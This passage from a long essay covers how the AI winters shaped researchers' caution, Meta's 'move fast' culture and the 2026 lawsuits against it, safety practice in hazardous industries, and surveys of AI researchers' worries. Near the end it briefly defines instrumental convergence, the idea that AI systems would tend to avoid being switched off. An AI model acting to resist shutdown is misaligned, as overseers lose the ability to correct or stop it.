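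Bostrom thinks the field's earlier history has had a lasting cultural effect, making many mainstream researchers reluctant to associate themselves with excessive ambition. He adds that several other founders, including Minsky and McCarthy, shared Nilsson's complaint. If he is right, the caution outlasted the budget cuts that produced it, and younger researchers could learn it from their supervisors without losing a grant themselves.

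Nilsson was well placed to notice all this, but he was not neutral. DARPA ended his robot project in 1972 and cancelled another of his projects in 1987. He also belonged to the founding generation, whose ambitions had gone out of fashion, and older scientists in many fields complain that the young lack boldness. His account is still credible, partly because it agrees with what Schank said during the boom and what Senator wrote forty years later. But Nilsson wrote of "some" researchers, and nobody seems to have measured how many avoided human-level AI because it was embarrassing and how many found other problems more interesting.

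### Other explanations for the narrowing

The winters cannot fully explain the turn to narrow work, because some of it began earlier. Work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds, began at Stanford in 1965, before the ALPAC report. DENDRAL was an early model for the expert systems of the 1980s.

It is also unclear how much money the field as a whole lost in the first winter. The histories that Muehlhauser compares differ on when that winter began and how severe it was. Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding. If he is right, the shift of the 1970s happened while total funding held up reasonably well. Funding could still have contributed to the shift, because a sponsor can change what researchers do by attaching conditions to the same sum. But the word "collapse" fits British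 AI and machine translation better than AI as a whole.

Researchers also had good technical reasons to narrow their goals. Many early programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. A sliding puzzle with eight tiles has 181,440 reachable arrangements, and one with fifteen tiles has about ten trillion. A method that worked on a small problem could therefore be useless on a slightly larger one. Muehlhauser quotes Nilsson as saying in 1995 that one reason for the move to expert programs was that building general systems was "very hard". Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU could hold a conversation about a table of toy blocks, also gave up that line of work. Nilsson suggests that Winograd had seen how much knowledge even such a small world required.

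These technical reasons also influenced the funders. Jack Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989 and oversaw some of its cuts, argued that AI had repeatedly succeeded in particular areas and then failed to reach its broader goals. He expected faster progress where established scientific methods applied. Because he had the power to act on this technical judgment, the winter and the technical difficulty were not really separate causes in his case.

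Funding tied to products probably narrowed research and shortened its horizons during the boom as much as the cuts did afterwards. Schank made his complaint in 1984, when there was more money than researchers could use. The winters may have mattered most because they came straight after a boom that had drawn researchers into applied work, leaving them no chance to return to the hard problems.

Better scientific standards also explain part of the turn to narrower work. In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, Cohen and Howe (1988) complained that researchers were wasting opportunities to study "the intelligent artifacts we build at great expense", and proposed ways to evaluate each stage of a project. Good evaluation requires a defined task and a measure of success. Researchers had both for speech recognition, but they had no agreed test of progress towards general intelligence. A field that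 demanded evidence would therefore have drifted towards narrower problems even with a secure budget. Nilsson himself writes that the work of this period was "technically and mathematically deeper than before", so what he called a concern for respectability was presumably in part a concern for good science.

The evidence suggests that the AI winters strengthened and prolonged a turn to short-term, narrow work that had already begun. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the commercial boom and the difficulty of the problem. Shakey is the clearest case of a sponsor cutting general research short, because Nilsson knew what his team wanted to do next and why DARPA refused to fund it.

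### Whether the winters suppressed thought about consequences

Nilsson's testimony is about what researchers tried to build, and it does not show that they stopped thinking about the effects of their work. Direct evidence of that would be a researcher's statement that he had avoided writing about risk because he feared for his funding or reputation. Nilsson, Schank and McDermott did not say this. Powell's argument about the Serbelloni group comes closest, but it is tentative on this point.

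The indirect argument is still plausible. If researchers find it embarrassing to discuss human-level machines, they will also find it hard to discuss how to control them. Muehlhauser believes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility. He knows of no survey between Michie's 1972 poll and one in 2005 that asked experts when to expect it. This is consistent with the subject having lost its standing, but researchers who merely thought human-level AI was far away would have behaved the same way.

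The timing of the published criticism fits this explanation less well. Weizenbaum's book appeared in 1976 and Boden's survey of social implications in 1977, both during what historians usually count as the first AI winter. The loss of respectability also cannot explain neglect of all long-run consequences, because many, such as unemployment and surveillance, do not depend on human-level AI, and researchers could discuss them without making embarrassing forecasts.

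Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, raised these same subjects at the AAAI panel. He had just attended a seminar run by the writer Isaac Asimov, at which members of the public tried to draw up a "human impact statement" for AI. He reported that their fears were as exaggerated as their hopes, but that neither was groundless. AI researchers were designing vision systems for factory robots that would put people out of work, he said, and governments could use large databases to harass their citizens. He could also imagine a language program that monitored telephone calls, the use Weizenbaum had feared. People expected physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so he thought it reasonable to expect something similar of AI researchers. He asked the community to take a position on the long-run problems.

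According to the record by McDermott and colleagues, the panel did not take up his suggestion. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", and the later discussion was about funding, training and what customers expected from AI. The researchers were preoccupied with the fear of a winter, which may have left them little attention for anything else. But no winter had arrived and money was plentiful, so the neglect of social consequences evidently did not require an actual collapse.

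The neglect was not complete. In 1984 Nilsson published an article in AAAI's magazine on how AI might affect employment and income. He argued that machines would reduce the need for human labour and that society would have to find other ways to distribute wealth. The article's publication shows that the subject was not taboo, though one article by a former AAAI president does not establish what ordinary members thought.

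Researchers may also have worried less about long-term consequences because their narrower goals gave them less reason to. Nilsson writes that during the second winter the emphasis moved to using AI "to help humans rather than to replace them", and that researchers became content to add bits of intelligence to larger computer systems. Someone improving a database search had much less cause to worry about losing control of a machine than someone trying to build a general intelligence. The habit of not asking about long-term consequences became a problem only later, when the systems grew more capable.

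### From the AAAI panel to the AGI companies

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Its members considered the possible loss of human control, nearer-term disruption, and legal and ethical problems.

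In an interim report that August, the chairs wrote that the group was sceptical of an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described, and of any large-scale loss of control. But they favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid unexpected outcomes. The panel is some evidence against a strong version of Bostrom's theory, since some of the field's most respectable members had spent time on a supposedly embarrassing subject. But it also shows that most of them were far from treating loss of control as a practical problem.

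The subject became much more public around 2015, after Bostrom's book and warnings from famous people outside the field. Some leading researchers were dismissive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But in January 2015 many prominent researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, which called for work on making AI robust and beneficial.

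These replies sound like the caution that Nilsson described, but they are weak evidence that the winters caused it. Ng was a child during the second winter, so he could only have picked up its attitudes from others. He and Brooks also gave a straightforward reason for their views, that existing systems were nowhere near dangerous. Ng didn't dismiss all long-run consequences, since he thought AI's effect on jobs deserved much more attention than killer robots.

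The best evidence that long-term thinking survived the AI winters comes from the founders of companies that set out to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when most of the field still avoided the phrase. In a 2011 interview, Legg named AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement that human-level AI could bring unimaginable benefits and, if built or used wrongly, equally unimaginable damage. They also said that the field's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive.

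Anthropic's first announcement, in May 2021, was milder. The company described large AI systems as useful but unpredictable and hard to understand, and promised research to make them more reliable. Its founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, explained their fears of catastrophe at length in a March 2023 statement. By then ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, so that statement took less courage than Legg's remark in 2011.

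These cases partly support the indirect argument. The founders who were willing to talk about human-level AI also talked about its dangers, as Turing and Good had done, so a field that avoided the subject might well have neglected the dangers too. But the founders could equally have talked about both because they believed AGI was achievable fairly soon. Someone who expects to build such a machine has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in three hundred years.

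The founding statements show that the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took human-level AI seriously from the start and knew that people feared it. Their companies' later behavior therefore cannot be explained by a funding winter that taught researchers to think small and overlook distant consequences. However, the statements are evidence only of stated concern, and they come from a small group whose members had chosen an unfashionable goal. They provide little evidence about the engineers the companies later hired, or about the many developers elsewhere who were still building narrow products.

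## "Move fast and break things": what technology firms' own documents show

Google and Meta, two of the companies that now train frontier models, first grew rich on web products. Meta, known as Facebook until 2021, coined the software industry's best-known rule about speed, "move fast and break things". Outsiders can judge its foresight better than most companies' because a former employee and several lawsuits have made some of its internal papers public. The record suggests that Meta quickly corrected mistakes that slowed it down but took much longer to act on harm to its users.

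### The motto

Facebook's programmers used the motto from the company's early years, according to Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?*. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, explained it to investors in the *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (2012), part of the company's 1 February filing to sell shares to the public. He argued that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. "If you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough", he wrote (reprinted by NBC Bay Area). He also favoured "quickly releasing and learning from smaller iterations" over trying to get everything right at once (quoted by the blogger Constable).

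For engineers, the rule made a working prototype more important than a plan. Fortune (2012) described them staying up all night to mock up new features, under posters that read "Done is better than perfect". An intern's idea could become a product, and managers would scrap even the traditional profile page if something better seemed possible. As a result, engineers tolerated some bugs and released products that were "not always fully baked", as The Washington Informer put it. VentureBeat observed at the time that many programmers and entrepreneurs had long worked by principles similar to Facebook's, and that business books such as Eric Ries's *The Lean Startup* taught such principles.

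Another of the company's sayings was "Code wins arguments". Testing a prototype can show whether a feature works and whether people click on it, but not how it will affect them over five years.

Zuckerberg replaced the motto in April 2014 with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). He promised outside developers that Facebook's main programming interfaces would stay stable for two years and that its engineers would fix major bugs within 48 hours, The Next Web (2014) reported. He explained that breaking things "wasn't helping us to move faster" because engineers had to stop and repair what they had broken. Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, read the change as a renewed commitment to efficiency. That seems right, though BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* also quotes Zuckerberg conceding that the company's hacker culture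 was "inherently focused on us" and not on the people it served. Still, apart from an anonymous way to log in to apps, he mostly offered reliability for developers that day.

### When release and repair works

Zuckerberg's rule is a good one for many products. Suppose a team wants a better sign-up page. It could spend ten weeks planning one, or it could show a new version to one per cent of visitors each week and get ten trials with real people, whose behaviour planners often guess wrongly. If a version fails, sign-ups drop within hours and the team restores the old page. Only a few people are slightly annoyed. Waiting leaves users without improvements and hides faults that only real use would expose, so a team in this position that never breaks anything is probably wasting time.

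The method works only if errors do little harm and the firm notices them soon, knows which change caused them, and can undo them. It also helps if the people who can undo an error suffer from it. Facebook's own engineers lost time to bugs, and outside developers complained when updates broke their apps, so the company had good reason to change its rule in 2014.

The Cambridge Analytica affair met none of these conditions. Facebook told investors in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) that the success of outside app developers was "key to increasing user engagement". One outside app, a personality quiz, harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used it to target advertisements for the 2016 US election. The app caused no visible malfunction, and most of the people affected had no way to notice the harvesting.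 Facebook could change its rules for apps, but it could not take back data that had already been copied.

The affair took a decade to reach a verdict in New Mexico, the only state to take it to trial. In September 2026 a jury found more than 43 million violations of consumer law, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. According to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the company's misleading statements or was harmed by them. Meta had already said it would appeal, and it may win on that point. If the harm is spread so thinly that lawyers still dispute its existence ten years later, an engineer watching a dashboard would not have caught it.

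### The research leaked in 2021

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing reports based on them in September 2021. The documents included the company's 2020 research on Instagram, its photo-sharing app, in which 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The newspaper reported that top executives had reviewed the research and that a presentation to Zuckerberg had cited it.

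Haugen told the US Senate that the company had ignored such findings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats her charge and adds that Meta's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News". The room's name is weak evidence, and the charge is slightly overstated, because Instagram had tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, partly to reduce social pressure. The tests showed no clear gain in well-being, and in 2021 the company made the change optional. It also suspended work on an Instagram for children under 13, but only after the leak, so public pressure may explain that decision better than the research does.

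The company replied that journalists had misread the studies. It said that teenage girls with a given problem were more likely to say Instagram made it worse than better for only one of twelve problems, body image. It added that some of the work involved only about 40 teenagers and that none of it measured cause and effect. The last point is correct, because people are poor judges of what causes their moods. But Facebook had far better data than any outside scientist, and its survey results gave it good reason to run the larger study that would settle the matter. At the least, the leak shows that the company knew of a possible long-run harm before the public did.

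### The trials of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It also found that both companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom her lawyers called Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment for "malice, oppression or fraud", and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, as CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

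Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that US law shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the jurors had to set aside the posts and videos and judge design features such as endless feeds and automatic play. Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that the platforms alone caused her illness. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. According to YouTube's data, she spent an average of one minute a day on its endless short videos.

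Zuckerberg acknowledged at the trial that internal documents showed Meta knew children under 13 were on its app. He said he had always wished for faster progress in identifying them. According to The News' *‘Addictive by design’*, expert and executive testimony also suggested that Meta prioritized young users because they were more likely to stay for years. If so, the company was able to think long term, at least about keeping its customers.

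Zuckerberg denied that the company had tried to increase screen time. "If you make your product better, then people will use it more," he said, in testimony that Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Meta, YouTube responsible for California teen’s addiction to social media* quotes. The 2012 filing sets engagement as a goal, not minutes, so it doesn't directly contradict him. But in it the company told investors that some advertisers came to Facebook "because of the amount of time that users spend with us", and put that time at 9.7 billion minutes a day on personal computers alone. The company therefore had a financial interest in screen time, whether or not anyone set a target for it.

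In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta had argued that Section 230 shielded it because Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and so did YouTube (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). No news of a ruling on either appeal had appeared by mid-November.

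Thousands of similar lawsuits were still pending at the end of October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Some of the most prominent cases have ended in settlements, without a court deciding what the companies knew. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended a federal trial and settled the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other reports put the sum at up to $18 billion. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because Meta settled with both plaintiffs around the time the trial opened, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The companies have also won in court, as when a California appeals court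 refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Curley's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026).

New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta partly punishes the company for what it said. The jury found several of Zuckerberg's public assurances deceptive, including "We do not profit from misinformation or hate". The Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* objects that this treats honest but imperfect enforcement of a policy as a lie. If the judgment survives, companies will take a greater legal risk when they express concern, which will make such statements more credible but also give companies a reason to promise less.

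### Safety culture in hazardous industries

Engineers in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power cannot rely on repairing errors after release, so they have had to develop other habits. Kroll and colleagues review these in their July 2026 paper. (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title recalls *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry.) They draw on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and the main practices are these:

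- Staff treat near misses and small irregularities as information about the whole system, even if nothing has gone badly wrong.
- After a failure, investigators look for what to change before they look for someone to blame.
- Many people share the work of safety, but it is clear who makes each decision.
- Records allow an investigator to trace an accident back through the design, as an aircraft's flight recorder does for its last hours.
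- Teams rehearse failures, or imagine before a launch that the project has already failed and ask why.
- Critics have access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

The role of critics is the hardest to get right. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate. This had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a formality. Sincere dissent can fail too. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than its rockets were designed for, but they could not stop the launch.

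This is why the paper warns that culture "is not an operating system", a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey. A company cannot install a safety culture like a program and expect accidents to fall. A good culture may make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision stands only if the airline has already agreed to accept a short-term loss, such as a late flight, to avoid a crash.

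Most of the paper's cases are failures in the older industries, which weakens the contrast with software firms. Operators at Chernobyl ran a safety test late at night because factories needed the power during the day to meet quarterly quotas. Boeing, under business pressure, told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX had already been proven on a military aircraft, although the two versions differed in important ways. These industries also learned many of their rules from fatal accidents, which means they too fixed problems after release, once people had died. Kroll and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster, so they cannot say how many organisations with the same faults avoided disaster.

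Kroll and colleagues take their best example of speed under control from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up the budget, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately awkward and requires a written review. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders have committed themselves in advance to valuing reliability over the next launch. They add that a firm may make this commitment on its own when downtime hurts its business, but that when safety conflicts with the firm's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

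### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies resemble other technology firms most in their incentives. If a chatbot crashes or insults customers, its maker loses money within days, so one would expect the maker to fix it whatever its views on the long run. But if the chatbot slowly makes users worse at their jobs, the maker loses no money for years and may even earn more. Prompt fixes for crashes and insults are therefore weak evidence that a company cares about slower harms. AI companies can also adapt the error budget by deciding, before testing a model, which results would delay its release. Outsiders can then check whether the company kept to that decision.

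The conditions for release and repair hold for only some AI products. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo what people have already done with it. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, it cannot recall the copies. Nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about extinction as a distraction from present harm, so they do not discuss such accidents, but lessons from aviation are least useful there.

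Meta's papers about Instagram are poor evidence of what AI developers believe, even within Meta. They concern feeds and notifications, and many of their authors had no part in building language models. Meta and Google have also hurried AI launches, but showing that requires separate evidence. The founders of OpenAI and DeepMind discussed the dangers of their technology before they had a product, which Facebook's founder did not do in his letter to investors.

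The people who chose the documents also had a purpose. Haugen copied what alarmed her, and the plaintiffs' lawyers showed jurors what helped their clients, though the companies' lawyers could answer with favourable papers of their own. The selection also makes firms that studied their harms look worse than firms that didn't, because a firm that never studied its effect on teenagers would have had no such research to leak. AI companies' lawyers have presumably learned from the verdicts that such research can be used against a firm. Kroll and colleagues already list it as a warning sign when an AI firm routes research on harm through its legal and publicity departments.

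## Surveys of what AI researchers worry about

Leaked papers and court exhibits show only what somebody chose to reveal about one company, whereas a survey can put the same question to thousands of researchers, most of whom never say anything in public about risk. In the main surveys, about 3 per cent of AI researchers name extinction or a similar catastrophe as their greatest worry, but the median estimate of the probability of such an outcome is 5 or 10 per cent. Many researchers evidently take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously, but few worry about it more than the harm they expect from the way people use AI.

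### The London survey

The largest survey comes from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team published a first report in 2025 and this paper in March 2026. The stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it. The analysis uses 4,260 responses.

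One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, appearing in 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Alignment and control, meaning making AI follow human values and keeping it under human control, appeared in 4.0 per cent, and existential risk in 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

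The boundaries between these categories affect the last figure. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" did not count as existential risk, and neither did one that said AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Adding disempowerment, general safety, and alignment and control to existential risk gives 10 per cent at most, since some answers may count more than once. That is still a small minority, but three times the figure in the UCL team's abstract.

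The 3 per cent figure also understates how many researchers think about long-run consequences. One respondent feared "massive unemployment" because AI might replace white-collar jobs entirely. Others named inequality, the loss of human skills, or the concentration of power in a few companies. All of these can take years to appear, and some may be very hard to reverse.

The respondents were optimistic overall. Some 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI equalled or outweighed the risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a 2023 survey. But people who judge AI favourably overall can still have serious worries about it. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which sorted people by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9 per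 cent, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were positive, and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. Among the public, only 21.2 per cent were ambivalent. The survey of scientists again had a low response rate, at 8 per cent.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, which summarised Michie's 1972 poll, has run its own survey of people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, then fell to 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part.

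The best-known survey question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, also found that 68 per cent of respondents thought machines that could outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

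AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 survey until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question had risen to 10 per cent, while a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

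The median answer doubled from 5 to 10 per cent in fourteen months, but opinion probably changed less than that. Most people answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, already answered 10 per cent or more. If many answers are exactly 5 or 10 per cent, the median can jump from 5 to 10 as soon as more than half of respondents answer 10 or more.

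Respondents also disagreed widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. He concludes that non-experts cannot rely on a consensus because there isn't one. That is a fair reading, and it means any single figure for what AI researchers believe is misleading.

People often drop the exact wording of the survey question in public debate. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose position is that superintelligence built with current methods would end in catastrophe, told TVW that the median view among the surveyed researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His version leaves out disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question included. Somebody who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could give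 a high answer to the AI Impacts question and a low one to Scher's version.

Another 10 per cent estimate that circulated in 2026 refers to a much smaller disaster. More than 270 experts took part in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which would fall far short of ending humanity.

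### One respondent, two surveys

Dana is an invented researcher who could have received both surveys. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction or something comparably permanent, and a 60 per cent chance that it will spread seriously harmful misinformation. The risk of misinformation is what bothers her when she reads the news. She still expects AI to do more good than harm.

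| Question | Dana's answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UCL: the one thing that most worries her | Misinformation | Under misinformation, with nothing under existential risk |
| UCL: risks against benefits | Benefits are greater | Among the 87 per cent |
| AI Impacts: probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 per cent | Exactly at the 2023 median |
| AI Impacts: concern that misinformation deserves | Substantial | Among those who see cause for substantial concern |

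If every respondent had held Dana's views, the UCL team would have correctly reported that nobody was most worried about existential risk, and AI Impacts would have correctly reported a median of 5 per cent.

Dana could also have answered the UCL question differently without changing any of her beliefs. She took "most worries" to mean the harm she thought most likely. If she had also weighed each harm by its size, she might have reasoned that a 5 per cent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and written "extinction". A colleague who puts the chance at 1 per cent but worries about it a great deal might write the same. So we can't tell from the UCL figure how likely researchers think extinction is, or from the AI Impacts figure how much they think about it.

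In a small poll between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers both kinds of question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, more than named any other danger. Yet more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. The two groups may overlap more than the labels suggest, because Cybernews counted biological weapons as malicious use. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic is worried about both misuse and catastrophe.

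AI Impacts' results also fit this pattern. In 2023 it asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. AI Impacts reports that for each one, at least a third of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and for misinformation more than half did. People express several worries when they can, and a question that allows only one answer hides the others.

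### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object not only to the wording of one AI Impacts question but also to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks in other terms. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

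Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, made a similar complaint about the 2023 survey. He declined to take part after reading the questions, and told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Respondents had to assume in some questions that machines able to outperform people at every task would be built, which can change their answers considerably. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they do, should answer 10 per cent with that assumption and 5 per cent without it.

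AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the result does not depend on one phrasing. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered questions about outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and the median was 5 per cent for three of the four versions used and 10 per cent for the fourth. This is good evidence that the figure did not come from a single badly worded question. It does not meet the UCL team's objection, because every version required a numerical answer about an extreme outcome. A respondent who has never thought about extinction can still type "5", which looks the same as a considered estimate.

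The surveys give some reason to distrust their numbers. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when people will be able to automate every occupation. One would expect similar answers, but in the 2024 survey respondents saw an even chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. If wording can move a forecast by 56 years, the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent chance of extinction means little.

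The UCL team is therefore right that such estimates are imprecise, but it reads too much into its result. It takes the 3 per cent, and the many answers about use and misuse, as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. A question about a person's greatest worry cannot establish that, because Dana gives the same answer as someone who thinks extinction is impossible. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have meant different things by it, but this much agreement would be surprising from people who think AI is an ordinary tool.

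Refusals to answer can distort a survey. If other sceptics declined to answer, as Dietterich did, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which is partly reassuring. But this check can only compare traits that the organisers know for people who did not reply, and they don't know those people's opinions of AI risk. The UCL survey has the same problem and a lower response rate, although its broader subject probably put off fewer people on either side.

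### Support for safety work, and knowledge of it

Researchers agree more about what to do than about how large the danger is. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought the field should give safety research higher priority. A majority also wanted machine-learning institutions to review work for possible harm before publishing it, even though such reviews could delay the respondents' own papers.

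The 2023 AI Impacts survey also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, although respondents disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They did not have to say whether they would move to safety research themselves or accept a smaller budget for their current work, so their answers are evidence only of stated concern.

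*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that asked AI experts how much they knew about the subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, and 42 per cent that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

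Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it. For "instrumental convergence", the share was about 63 per cent, while 21 per cent knew the term fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Wiener and Good were worrying about related problems by the 1960s.

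Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

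However, his evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Most of the ten safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would naturally both know the terms and be worried. Field also asked respondents for their opinions again after they had read a short passage, which in most cases warned of danger. Their views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might have expected a bigger change, though a few minutes' reading is a modest test.

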